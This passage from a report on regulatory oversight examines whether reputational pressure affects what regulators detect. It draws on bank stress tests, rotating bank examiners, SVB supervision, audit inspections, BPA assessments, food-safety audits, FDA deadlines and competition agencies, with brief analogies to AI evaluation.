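One explanation is scenario design. The US scenario was not especially harsh. Critics called it too mild at the time, and unemployment came close to the level it assumed. The European scenarios left out what worried investors most, a default by a euro-area government. The 2010 test applied losses only to government bonds that banks held for trading, although banks held most of their government bonds to maturity. The 2011 scenario also left out a default, and six days after the results came out, euro-area leaders announced a plan under which private investors would take losses on Greek debt. Dexia had also financed long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and a test of capital would not show whether its lenders were about to stop lending.

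But European officials had reasons to avoid harsher scenarios. European governments were insisting that no euro country would default, and an EU body that modelled a default would have contradicted them. The national supervisors who supplied much of the analysis would also have had to fail banks that they had previously called sound. These motives fit blame avoidance, but US regulators had just as much to be embarrassed about in 2009, after failing to prevent the worst banking crisis since the 1930s. Concern for reputation can't explain by itself why the US regulators reported a large shortfall and the Europeans a tiny one.

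The lack of a backstop explains more. Announcing that a bank needs capital can start a run on it unless someone is ready to provide the money. The US Treasury was ready, while several European governments could barely borrow for themselves. Spain is a helpful case because it had set up a public fund to recapitalise its banks. Spanish banks made up five of the seven failures in 2010 and five of the eight in 2011. (Spain also submitted far more of its banking sector than other countries did, including many small savings banks, so the comparison isn't clean.)

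Two Irish banks were tested first without a backstop and then with one. Ireland's rescue programme set aside up to €35 billion for its banks. In March 2011 the Irish central bank, which had hired BlackRock to estimate loan losses, announced that four banks needed €24 billion. About €18.5 billion of this was for the two banks that had passed the European test eight months earlier. The backstop was not the only change, because the central bank also had new leaders and a higher capital requirement, and the economy had worsened. Still, the later test shows that a regulator could find very large capital shortfalls in these banks once it had outside help and money to cover them.

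The pass marks in the 2011 European test were falsely reassuring, but the European Banking Authority, which ran the test, published enough data for readers to discover this themselves. It released roughly 3,000 figures for each bank, including the bank's holdings of government debt. Analysts who thought the scenario too gentle could put in their own losses on Greek bonds and recalculate the results.

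### Two examiners, one bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses American bank supervision to distinguish a lenient examiner from a healthy bank, which comparisons between countries can't do. Many American banks have a state charter, and both a state agency and a federal one supervise them. To reduce paperwork, a 1994 law let the two agencies take turns examining a bank, usually 12 or 18 months apart. The federal examiner comes from the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

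Examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that the same bank received from its two examiners between 1996 and 2010. The examiners took turns on a fixed schedule, so a weak bank was no more likely to be examined by one than by the other. If the choice of examiner made no difference, each would account for about half of all rating changes.

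| | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve member banks | 73% | 35% |
| Other state-chartered banks | 60% | 46% |
| All banks in the sample | 62% | 45% |

Federal examiners made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. They were stricter on every component of the rating, and the gap was largest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Only banks rated 1 or 2 qualified for the rotation, so the two groups of examiners were disagreeing about banks that had recently received good ratings.

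Banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits while a federal examiner was in charge. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal team arrived, so banks were evidently preparing for the tougher examination. Lending did not grow more slowly under federal supervision, which suggests that stricter supervision did little to reduce the supply of credit, at least in the short run.

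The rotation itself loosened supervision. Previously, both examiners had overseen each bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues tracked banks for two years before and after they moved to alternating exams, and compared them with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. The banks in the rotation received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans, apparently because they saw the stricter examiner half as often.

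This doesn't prove that the stricter examiner was right. In criticising an earlier draft, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012), which represents the state agencies, rejected the premise "that a harsher rating must be correct" and pointed out that examiners often deal with a problem without changing the rating. It also objected that the exams are not independent, because state and federal staff discuss their conclusions. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because discussion should bring the ratings closer together, and a large gap remained.

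Agarwal and colleagues tried to settle the question by looking at what happened to the banks. States with a wider gap had more bank failures, and the FDIC sold the assets of their troubled banks at deeper discounts. Individual banks were 40% more likely to later become a "problem bank" for each one-standard-deviation increase in their past gap. But a problem bank is one that examiners rate 4 or 5, so federal examiners' strictness contributed to both the past gap and the later problem-bank status. The failures and asset sales are better evidence because they don't depend on a rating, though they only allow comparisons between states.

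The most useful part of the study for symbolic assurance is its attempt to explain the leniency. Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations: state examiners might want to protect the local economy, they might lack skill or resources, or the banks might have captured them. These results stand out:

- When local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, state examiners were about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones. A similar fall in house-price growth widened the gap by about 20%.
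- States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.
- The number of examiners per bank and the size of the agency's budget made no systematic difference.
- Measures of corruption in state government did not predict leniency. Nor did a "revolving door" seem to cause it, since states whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were stricter.

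The last result is hard to interpret because Agarwal and colleagues treat examiners' moves into finance both as a test for the revolving door and as a sign of skill. Skilled examiners may attract job offers and resist the temptation to be lenient, or the effects of skill and the revolving door may partly cancel out.

The unemployment result is stronger evidence of motive, because unemployment can double in two years while examiners' skill changes slowly. Recessions may instead weaken supervision by overwhelming examiners with troubled banks, and CSBS did report that the financial crisis had stretched staff too thin for some on-site visits. But if workload were the main cause, states with more examiners per bank should have been stricter, and they weren't. State examiners probably did go easier on banks when strictness threatened local jobs, which is a different motive from protecting the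 agency's own reputation.

CSBS also described the opposite pressure. When the whole industry is in trouble and everyone is watching the regulators, it wrote, examiners find it harder to leave a bank's rating at 2 than to downgrade it to 3. If so, public scrutiny can cause more false alarms as well as fewer misses.

### Silicon Valley Bank: problems found and left open

CSBS defended state examiners by citing official reviews of failed banks, which had found that examiners identified risks reasonably well. It conceded that regulators had not always pushed banks hard enough to correct those risks. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, later became the best-known example of this failure. Depositors withdrew $40 billion in one day in March 2023, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, and the bank was expecting requests for another $100 billion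 when the state shut it down.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It blamed the bank's managers and directors for failing to manage their risks. It also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had done too little about the vulnerabilities they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Supervisors had told the bank in late 2022 that they planned to downgrade its rating for interest-rate risk, but it collapsed before they did.

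Supervisors missed some of the risk at Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed's inspector general found that they had failed to scrutinise how rising interest rates would affect the bank's investments (ABA Banking Journal, *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed's supervision of SVB*, 2023). But the 31 open findings are hard to blame on a low detection rate, because supervisors had already identified those problems.

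The Fed also had the authority to act, since it can order a bank to change its practices. Its review instead cited pressure on staff, who said that in earlier years they had felt pushed to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher standard of proof and show that they had followed due process. The review acknowledged that no formal policy had required them to wait, but some had delayed action while they gathered more evidence. An examiner under that pressure has a reason to record a finding and go no further, because the finding will be on file if the bank fails, whereas an enforcement order could lead to a dispute with the bank and with the examiner's own superiors. This self-protective motive is an inference, since staff who were simply doing what they thought their bosses wanted would have given much the same interviews.

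The reviewers had reputations to protect as well. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, had taken charge of supervision in July 2022, after the changes that the review criticised. He had less than seven weeks to complete it, and the Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged in the preface that longer work could lead to different conclusions. His successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned a new review from an outside firm. She presented its first results in September 2026 and argued that they supported her plans for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). She later said that supervisors had known of the bank's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (EconoTimes, 2026).

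Bowman's critics suspect that the new review will draw attention away from deregulation. Another letter published by the Senate Banking Committee says that both official inquiries of 2023 had pointed to a 2019 rule that loosened requirements for banks of this size. Campbell (2026), in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, quotes the lead investigator's promise to focus on "facts, not politics". The two reviews agree on the central fact that supervisors knew of serious weaknesses and did not get the bank to fix them. They differ mainly over why, and who takes the blame depends on the answer.

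### Did inspecting auditors improve audits?

Banks and other listed companies also pay private auditors to check their accounts. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect audit firms. Its inspectors review the files from some of a firm's audits and publish the serious deficiencies they find. An audit firm can respond by doing better audits or by keeping better files, and researchers have tried to work out which happened.

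In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies. He compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't because their governments refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors subject to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more often warned that a client might not survive. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings.

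More warnings could just mean more caution. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) addresses this problem. When inspectors criticised more of a firm's work on internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions about clients' controls. The increase included clients whose accounts contained misstatements, and who therefore deserved such opinions. A firm could not easily get that result by tidying its files, so this is probably the best evidence in this area that inspections raised a detection rate.

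But inspections can also reward better paperwork rather than better audits. Inspectors judge an audit largely from its file, and under the PCAOB's rules an auditor's spoken explanation is not enough to prove undocumented work. Auditors often complain that they now spend more time on documentation. In an extreme case, some senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors were about to examine, then reviewed those audits and revised the paperwork. The audit opinions had already been issued, so the revisions could improve the inspection results but could not help investors. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

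The published reports may not help readers much either. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that companies did not seem to use inspection reports when choosing an auditor. They argued that outsiders knew less about audit quality than they had under the previous system, in which audit firms reviewed each other. This is consistent with the later results, because inspections can make auditors more careful without telling the public which firms are good.

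Even a good audit covers only some of the risks people worry about. Starling Insights' *US GAO Flags Gaps in Bank Disclosure Oversight* (2026) notes that three of the 30 largest American banks collapsed in spring 2023, shortly after their auditors had finished. An auditor's main job is to judge whether the accounts are fair, and a bank with accurate accounts can still suffer a run. Depositors who took a clean audit to mean a safe bank were therefore overconfident.

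### Motive, skill or authority

The communication studies give the clearest evidence of a reputational motive, because a lack of skill or legal power wouldn't explain why BaFin answers governing parties more readily than outside experts. But this evidence covers only what regulators say in public. KPMG's behaviour also leaves little doubt about the motive, though in that case the inspected firm, not the regulator, was making its record look better.

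Of the studies of inspection itself, the rotating-examiner research comes closest to isolating motive, because it examines the effect of local unemployment. Limited skill explains its findings on training and experience just as well as motive does, and both probably played a part. A lack of authority and money explains the European stress tests at least as well as a wish to avoid embarrassment does. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had the legal authority, but the evidence doesn't show whether they were protecting themselves or following their superiors' wishes.

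None of these results directly shows that a financial regulator detected fewer problems because it feared for its reputation. To show that, a study would need to vary the reputational threat to a regulator while holding the regulator's skill, powers and budget constant, and then count the problems the regulator missed.

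## What does the record of food and drug regulators show?

Studies of bank supervisors mostly show how fear of criticism affects what a regulator says in public. Studies of food and drug regulators show more about technical work, because researchers can compare two agencies' assessments of the same chemical, or drugs that one agency approved at different points in its timetable. Some missed risks are also easier to see, because contaminated food and dangerous drugs make people ill.

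### Bisphenol A in France and the EU

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and small amounts of it pass into food. BPA can imitate the hormone oestrogen. Researchers have linked BPA to obesity, diabetes and reproductive disorders, among other conditions, but their studies have conflicted.

Two public agencies assessed the evidence on BPA and disagreed. In September 2011 ANSES, the French agency for food and environmental safety, warned that BPA had health effects even at low doses. In January 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU's institutions, concluded that BPA posed no health risk to consumers of any age at current levels of exposure.

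Rimkutė (2018), in *Organizational reputation and risk regulation*, asked whether the agencies' audiences could explain the difference. ANSES and EFSA suited the comparison because both had strong scientific resources, advised politicians without making the rules, and faced the same gaps in the evidence.

She read the agencies' scientific opinions and press releases, and reports in the trade publication Chemical Watch. In 2014 she interviewed 13 people: six academic experts, three people from industry, three agency staff and one campaigner. She also attended a meeting in Brussels about EFSA's public consultations, where she could compare what her interviewees had told her with how the agencies handled criticism there.

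Her first hypothesis was that an agency whose most powerful audiences all want the same thing will present itself as a guardian of their values. Her second was that an agency whose audiences disagree, with none strong enough to get its way, will resist their competing demands by pointing to the quality of its science.

ANSES was in the first position, with the most to fear from seeming indifferent to consumers' worries. Sixteen French campaign groups petitioned for an early ban, the health ministry asked the agency for several reports, and in October 2011 only two of the 350 deputies who took part voted against banning BPA in food packaging.

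EFSA's audiences wanted different things from it. Campaigners said its experts were too close to industry, while the plastics industry cited EFSA's opinion against the French one. France wanted stricter rules across the EU, but other governments did not join it, and the European Commission said it would wait for EFSA's conclusions. The main threat was to EFSA's scientific credibility. EFSA extended its deadlines several times and spent almost three years on the reassessment. One academic expert told Rimkutė, "We knew what we were writing would be read very carefully".

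The reputational threat seems to have made EFSA more painstaking, which threat-rigidity theory would not predict. Rimkutė's study wasn't designed to measure whether the threat also made the agency more likely to notice a real danger.

### The objection from ANSES

Rimkutė argued that ANSES had assessed only the hazard (whether BPA can cause harm) and not the risk, which also depends on how much BPA people take in. That choice made it easier to recommend a precautionary ban.

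ANSES's head, Roger Genet, objected in the same journal (Genet, 2019, *Regarding the publication of Dovilé Rimkute, ‘Organizational reputation and risk regulation’*). He wrote that the agency had chosen independent experts through an open call and followed standard review procedures, with no prior leaning towards protection. He also pointed out that ANSES published a full risk assessment in 2013, and that Rimkutė had relied on a press file from 2011.

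He was right about 2013. ANSES's *Bisphenol A*, the statement that accompanied the later report, estimates how much BPA people absorbed through food, air and skin. It describes a potential risk that exposure during pregnancy might affect the unborn child's mammary glands in a way that promotes tumours later. The experts had only "moderate" confidence in this. They did not assess the risk to young children, because too little was known. An agency that mainly wanted to look protective would have had little reason to withhold a judgement about young children.

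Genet's letter does less to undermine the account of 2011. EFSA's expert panel said that year that the French work was limited to identifying hazards, FoodBev reported. French politicians acted on it anyway, and Parliament passed its law against BPA in food packaging in December 2012, before ANSES had published any estimate of exposure.

Rimkutė acknowledged that she had not tested rival explanations, such as industry influence over EFSA or differences in how insulated the agencies were from politicians. Testing them would be hard with only two agencies and one chemical. The agencies attributed their disagreement to method. ANSES picked its key studies with a decision tree, while EFSA weighed the whole body of evidence. Two groups of scientists could easily disagree about method without considering their reputations.

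In *Managing technical reputation*, Demortain and Borraz (2022) study an episode in the BPA controversy in which EFSA changed its assessment method in response to the dispute. They treat the change as part of the work an agency does to gain credibility with particular audiences. If they are right, reputational pressure affected EFSA's analysis as well as its presentation.

But a method adopted to satisfy critics can still be an improvement. EFSA's *No consumer health risk from bisphenol A exposure* reported that new data and refined methods had cut the tolerable daily intake (the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk) from 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 4. Even the highest estimates of exposure were three to five times lower than the new limit. Food Packaging Forum's *ANSES opposes BPA opinion* reported that ANSES, commenting on the draft in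 2014, had complained that EFSA was using uncertainty as a reason to call some effects unlikely. In the final version, EFSA quantified the uncertainties, including those about the mammary gland, and built them into the limit.

### Was EFSA wrong in 2015?

EFSA reversed its conclusion on bisphenol A (BPA) in April 2023. *Bisphenol A in food is a health risk* reports that the agency cut the tolerable intake by a factor of about 20,000 because BPA appeared to increase a type of immune cell in mice. People of all ages were taking in more than the new limit.

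The European Commission then banned BPA in nearly all materials that touch food through *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024), with exceptions such as some filtration membranes that remove germs. The European Commission's reasons were that even tiny amounts passing into food could exceed the new limit, and that no laboratory method could reliably measure them at that level. The main transition period ended on 20 July 2026, according to Food Packaging Forum's *EU BPA ban reaches main transition deadline*.

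The 2023 limit is weak evidence that ANSES detected a danger that EFSA missed. EFSA's experts had much more to go on in 2023, including over 800 studies published since January 2013. They based the new limit on a mouse study that came out in 2016, so nobody could have used it in 2015. ANSES had also warned mainly about the mammary gland, but the 2023 limit is based on effects on the immune system, so the warning turned out to be justified for a different reason.

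Other agencies also dispute that the 2023 assessment was sound. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejects the new limit and has proposed one a thousand times higher.

| Assessment | Tolerable daily intake of BPA (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) |
|---|---|
| EFSA, before 2015 | 50,000 |
| EFSA, 2015 (temporary) | 4,000 |
| BfR's proposal | 200 |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 |

BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* lists the agency's objections. The mice with more of these immune cells showed no sign of illness. They lived in polycarbonate cages, a plastic made from BPA, so their true dose is unclear. EFSA converted the dose from mice to humans using blood measurements from only one or two animals at a time, over a single hour. A large American study of rats had looked for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no harmful ones.

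The European Medicines Agency (EMA) rejects the 2023 limit too. In a joint report with EFSA, EMA (2023) accepts that the mice had more of the immune cells but wants direct evidence that such an increase leads to disease. EFSA was willing to infer the link from the evidence as a whole. The agencies also weigh studies differently. The EMA usually bases its decisions on tests that follow official laboratory guidelines, while EFSA also drew on academic research that did not. *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies* (2024) notes that earlier assessments by both EFSA and the American FDA had relied on industry-funded studies that followed such guidelines.

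BfR's figure is still 20 times lower than EFSA's 2015 limit. EFSA estimated that year that many adults were taking in more than 200 nanograms per kilogram a day from food and other sources, although BfR thinks those estimates were two to four times too high. The 2015 limit therefore looks too generous to two of the three agencies, but their own figures differ by a factor of a thousand.

It is fairer to judge EFSA's 2015 work by whether it handled the evidence of the time sensibly and told readers how unsure it was. EFSA called its limit for bisphenol A temporary and named the rat study that might change it. But the title of its announcement, "No consumer health risk from bisphenol A exposure", left out that uncertainty.

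EFSA wrote a protocol for the 2023 reassessment in advance, with help from experts appointed by seven governments. The timeline in EFSA's *Bisphenol A and other bisphenols* shows that this work began in 2017. A published protocol prevents scientists from picking the studies they like and gives an agency a procedural defence. It may also have narrowed the evidence too far. BfR complains that, with few exceptions, EFSA considered only studies from 2013 to 2018, and so neglected relevant work from before and after.

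A dispute about a dangerous AI model could remain unresolved for a similar reason. If evaluators disagree about which test results predict real harm, they will also disagree about who missed a risk.

### A "superior" peanut plant

When food poisons people, it is harder to dispute that there was a problem. In March 2008 an auditor visited a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Blakely, Georgia, and rated its food safety "superior". The plant was already shipping peanuts and peanut paste contaminated with salmonella. The outbreak that followed is thought to have killed nine people, and officials estimated that it made 22,500 ill.

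The fullest account of the audit is a New York Times investigation, which Marler Clark, a law firm that represents victims of food poisoning, republished as *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009). Kellogg bought ingredients from the Peanut Corporation's plant and required it to have an annual audit. But the Peanut Corporation paid for the audit, and the auditor, Eugene Hatfield of the American Institute of Baking (AIB), had first won the business by approaching the plant's managers.

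The managers knew when the auditor was coming. He had less than a day to check a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. His expertise was in fresh produce, and he did not know that peanuts readily carry salmonella. The audit didn't require him to test for it. He did the kind of system-checking that Power described, confirming that the plant had a system for testing its products without asking to see any salmonella results. He therefore never learned that the company's own tests had found the bacteria.

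Hatfield had worried that he couldn't check the plant properly in a day and asked for longer. The Peanut Corporation agreed to pay for more time, but only in future audits. A standard audit of this kind cost about $1,000, while AIB's most thorough one cost $20,000 to $30,000, according to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*.

The rating may have made the plant more dangerous. When reporters asked workers why they had not pursued their own concerns, the workers mentioned the audits. The audits missed the problem and also discouraged the people who were better placed to find it.

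Nestlé had judged the same company very differently. Its own auditors visited the Blakely plant in 2002 and found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella. They found similar problems at the Texas plant in 2006, and Nestlé refused to buy from the company. *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (CIDRAP News, 2009) reports that members of Congress revealed this. Nestlé would have had to recall its own products if the peanuts were contaminated, so it had good reason to want its auditors to find any problems.

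Who paid for an inspection may matter less than it seems, though. State inspectors, who did not depend on the plant for business, also found only minor problems there. Another private firm listed nearly two dozen minor faults and still gave the plant 91 out of 100. The insurer AIG paid for that audit and was reassured by it, even though it had its own money at stake. According to the Peanut Corporation's lawyers, AIG then sold the company cover against the cost of a recall. AIB's president said in his own defence that his was not the only firm to give the plant a glowing report in 2008 (Food Engineering, *AIB claims mass media left out important information*, 2009).

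### The melons that scored 96%

In July 2011 a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, a score of 96%. Within weeks the farm's cantaloupes had caused the deadliest American outbreak of foodborne illness in decades. The CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2012) gives a final count of 33 deaths.

The farm had hired Primus Labs, which subcontracted the work to Bio Food Safety. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) summarises what congressional committee staff later learned from interviewing all three businesses. The auditor noted that the farm was not putting chlorine or any other disinfectant in the water it used to wash the melons, but the farm still received a high score. The FDA later named the lack of disinfectant as one of two probable causes of the contamination.

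The scoring rules explain why. The FDA had no specific regulations for cantaloupes, only draft guidance from 2009, and Bio Food Safety did not deduct points for ignoring guidance. "Guidelines are opinions", its president told the committee, whereas "regulations are law". The head of Primus Labs said that his firm checked clients against the industry's baseline standards and did not push them towards best practice, because doing so would have made it "a rogue element". Both men could say, probably correctly, that the audit had followed the agreed rules.

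The other probable cause was hard-to-clean washing equipment that the farm had bought second-hand after it had been used to process potatoes. The farm chose it partly because the same audit firm had advised replacing the old cooling system a year earlier. The auditor thought the old system might spread contamination because it recirculated its water. The audit did not include samples from the new equipment, which could have shown whether listeria was present. When FDA staff took 39 samples that September, 13 tested positive. After the outbreak, retailers began to demand such sampling in their audits.

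These two cases don't show how often private food audits miss serious problems. People know about them because outbreaks followed, and they are two among many audits. AIB alone inspected more than 10,000 sites in 2008. Many ratings of "superior" were no doubt deserved. Others may have been wrong without anyone finding out, because investigators never trace most food poisoning to a particular plant. One consultant told the New York Times that food companies get into trouble only if someone in the media traces an illness to them, and he compared the odds of that to those of a meteor strike.

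### Restaurant grades and inspectors' schedules

American restaurant inspectors usually work for local government, so the businesses they inspect can't hire or dismiss them, but their results can still be uninformative. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), the legal scholar Daniel Ho examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, focusing on San Diego and New York, which both make restaurants display a letter grade.

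In San Diego nearly every restaurant got an A, so the grades did little to help diners tell restaurants apart. New York's grades varied more, but a good score did little to predict how clean inspectors would find the restaurant next time. Some restaurants may really have changed between inspections, because a bad score gives the owner a reason to clean up. But diners read a grade months after the inspection, so it is useful only if it still reflects how clean the restaurant is.

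Grading also changed where New York's inspectors spent their time. The city reinspected restaurants that had missed an A, and owners could contest the result. Ho found that this drew inspectors away from places with more serious hazards. Owners complain about grades they think are unfair, but customers don't complain about hazards they don't know exist in restaurants that nobody has inspected.

Ho saw no discernible fall in foodborne illness after New York introduced its restaurant grades in 2010. With several more years of data, Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg found in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections* (2018) that, after grading began, salmonella infections declined about 5% a year faster in the city than in the rest of the state.

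The results from Los Angeles are a reason to be wary of such comparisons. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) credited the city's restaurant grade cards with a 20% drop in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, and their study became a standard argument for grading. Ho and two colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data and found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before Los Angeles introduced the cards, so illness would have fallen afterwards without them.

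An inspector's schedule affects how many violations they record. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed about 12,000 food-safety inspections in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and about 5% fewer when a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. They also became stricter after visiting a place with poor hygiene.

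Ibanez and Toffel estimated that inspectors would record roughly a tenth more violations if managers could remove the effects of the daily schedule and double the extra vigilance that follows a bad inspection, though some of the additional citations might be trivial. The study is a useful check on theories about blame, because inspectors can record fewer violations late in the day simply because they are tired and want to go home. An outsider who saw only the drop might wrongly suspect them of protecting someone's reputation. Managers could schedule the riskiest kitchens first, which would be much easier than reforming an institution.

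### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The FDA's drug reviewers work to deadlines that Congress and industry watch closely. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA promises to act on most applications within a set time, originally 12 months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one. Congress has to renew the programme every five years. A missed deadline is obvious immediately, but a safety problem that reviewers miss may take years to emerge.

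Carpenter, whose theory of reputation drew on the FDA, and his co-authors Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested the effect of these deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). Once the law was in force, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadline. The researchers compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times.

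| Later problem | Odds ratio, as first published | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Given a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| At least one dosage form discontinued by the maker | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn, for example, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The confidence intervals are wide because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons. The third outcome is also an imprecise measure of danger, because companies discontinue products for commercial reasons too.

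Three FDA staff members, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, disputed the study's data and conclusion in a letter to the journal a few months later. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected errors in their data but maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. The figures in the table predate that correction, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

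*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), which Carpenter wrote with three other political scientists, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, the panels of outside experts it consults about difficult drugs, suggested that this was because the deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review, when staff might otherwise have followed up a doubt or worked out how to warn doctors.

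Another explanation is that difficult applications take longer and also cause more trouble later. If this were the full explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have caused at least as much trouble as those approved just before it. Comparing the drugs approved just before the deadline with all other approvals doesn't settle this, because the other approvals include the quick and easy cases.

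The FDA could meet its deadline by approving a drug, refusing it, or telling the company what was still missing. The deadline alone therefore doesn't explain why reviewers approved doubtful drugs at the last moment. They may also have been giving in to pressure from companies and patients who were waiting for the drugs. AI evaluators are in a slightly different position, because their time often runs out when the developer is about to release the model.

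Deadlines may still have done more good than harm. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under the user-fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm, based on drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, was about 56,000 life-years. But those figures compare the whole programme with slower reviews, so they don't show that the last-minute rush was worthwhile. The FDA could probably have kept most of the benefit while giving reviewers with unresolved safety concerns a few more weeks.

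## What do competition regulators show about judging an agency by its output?

Competition regulators try to stop companies from fixing prices, abusing a monopoly or merging in ways that hurt their customers. Nobody can count the cartels that never formed because executives were afraid of getting caught, so politicians and journalists tend to judge these agencies by the number of cases they open and the fines they impose. They might judge an AI institute in much the same way, by the number of models it has tested or reports it has published.

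A competition agency's most visible output is an accusation, whereas a food auditor's is usually a pass. A competition agency that wants to look effective may therefore bring too many cases, or the wrong ones.

### Departures and arrivals

William Kovacic, an American law professor, chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2008 and early 2009. The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce federal competition law. In *Rating the Competition Agencies*, Kovacic (2009) argued that commentators judge an agency mainly by how many new cases it launches, with extra credit for front-page ones. He compared this to judging an airline by its departures without asking whether the planes arrive.

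In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the two agencies brought monopoly cases against IBM, the four largest makers of breakfast cereal and the eight largest oil refiners. The press covered all three cases extensively, and all three failed. The Justice Department's 1969 case against Otter Tail, a power company, attracted little attention, but it changed how competition law applied to regulated industries and prepared the way for the government's case against AT&T, the telephone monopoly.

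Kovacic and Hyman (2016), in *Consume or Invest*, explain why the oil case failed. Petrol prices had risen sharply and Congress wanted the FTC to do something, so the agency sued in 1973. It dropped the case eight years later, while still gathering evidence for a trial. Kovacic spent two years working on the case and recalls that everyone involved knew it was doomed. By the time a big case collapses, the people who launched it have usually left. One study they cite found that presidential appointees stayed for a median of only two and a half years.

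Short tenures also discourage leaders from spending on research, training and data, because their successors will get most of the benefit. In the 1970s the FTC kept launching monopoly cases based on economic theories that newer research had begun to undermine. Kovacic thinks it might have managed four such cases at once, but it took on eight. The FTC did better in the 1990s, when it built a database of consumer complaints that helps its staff spot frauds quickly. A tool like that can raise an agency's detection rate for years, but it doesn't appear in a count of cases.

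Kovacic's argument rests mostly on examples, and he had a stake in it. He served under the Bush administration, which Barack Obama's presidential campaign had said might have the weakest record of competition enforcement in half a century. Kovacic replied partly with case counts of his own, including the seven monopoly cases the FTC had started since 2001. Counts can be informative. He conceded that the Justice Department had started no monopoly cases since 1999, which is at least a reason to ask why.

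Leaders can also resist the temptation. In 2006 senators berated the FTC's chairman, Deborah Majoras, about high petrol prices. Her staff had found that hurricanes, not collusion, had caused them, and she refused to promise a crackdown.

### Do agencies produce more when their reputations are at stake?

Researchers have rarely studied how competition authorities manage their reputations, so there is less evidence than for finance and food regulators. *Presentational Management and the Pursuit of Regulatory Legitimacy* (2009) compares the British and Australian authorities and finds that both relied mainly on the mass media to reach their audiences. Armoogum's doctoral thesis examines what determines a competition authority's reputation, but it uses reputation as a proxy for performance, and the two may differ.

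In the most detailed study, *Mexico's battle with monopolies*, Arslan (2024) interviewed 48 experts and compiled the Mexican competition authority's enforcement record. Mexico had adopted its competition law under American influence, and the new authority had little political support at home. From the late 1990s its leaders pursued famous companies, above all the telecoms monopolies. Between 1999 and 2018 the authority punished 24 cases of monopoly abuse, compared with seven for the two American agencies combined. A former commissioner told Arslan that the authority had been trying to get its cases into the newspapers.

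The publicity worked. In 2011 the authority fined Telcel, a mobile phone company, $1 billion shortly before Congress was due to vote on strengthening the competition law. One former official expected the fine to stop the bill from passing, but it passed in less than a month.

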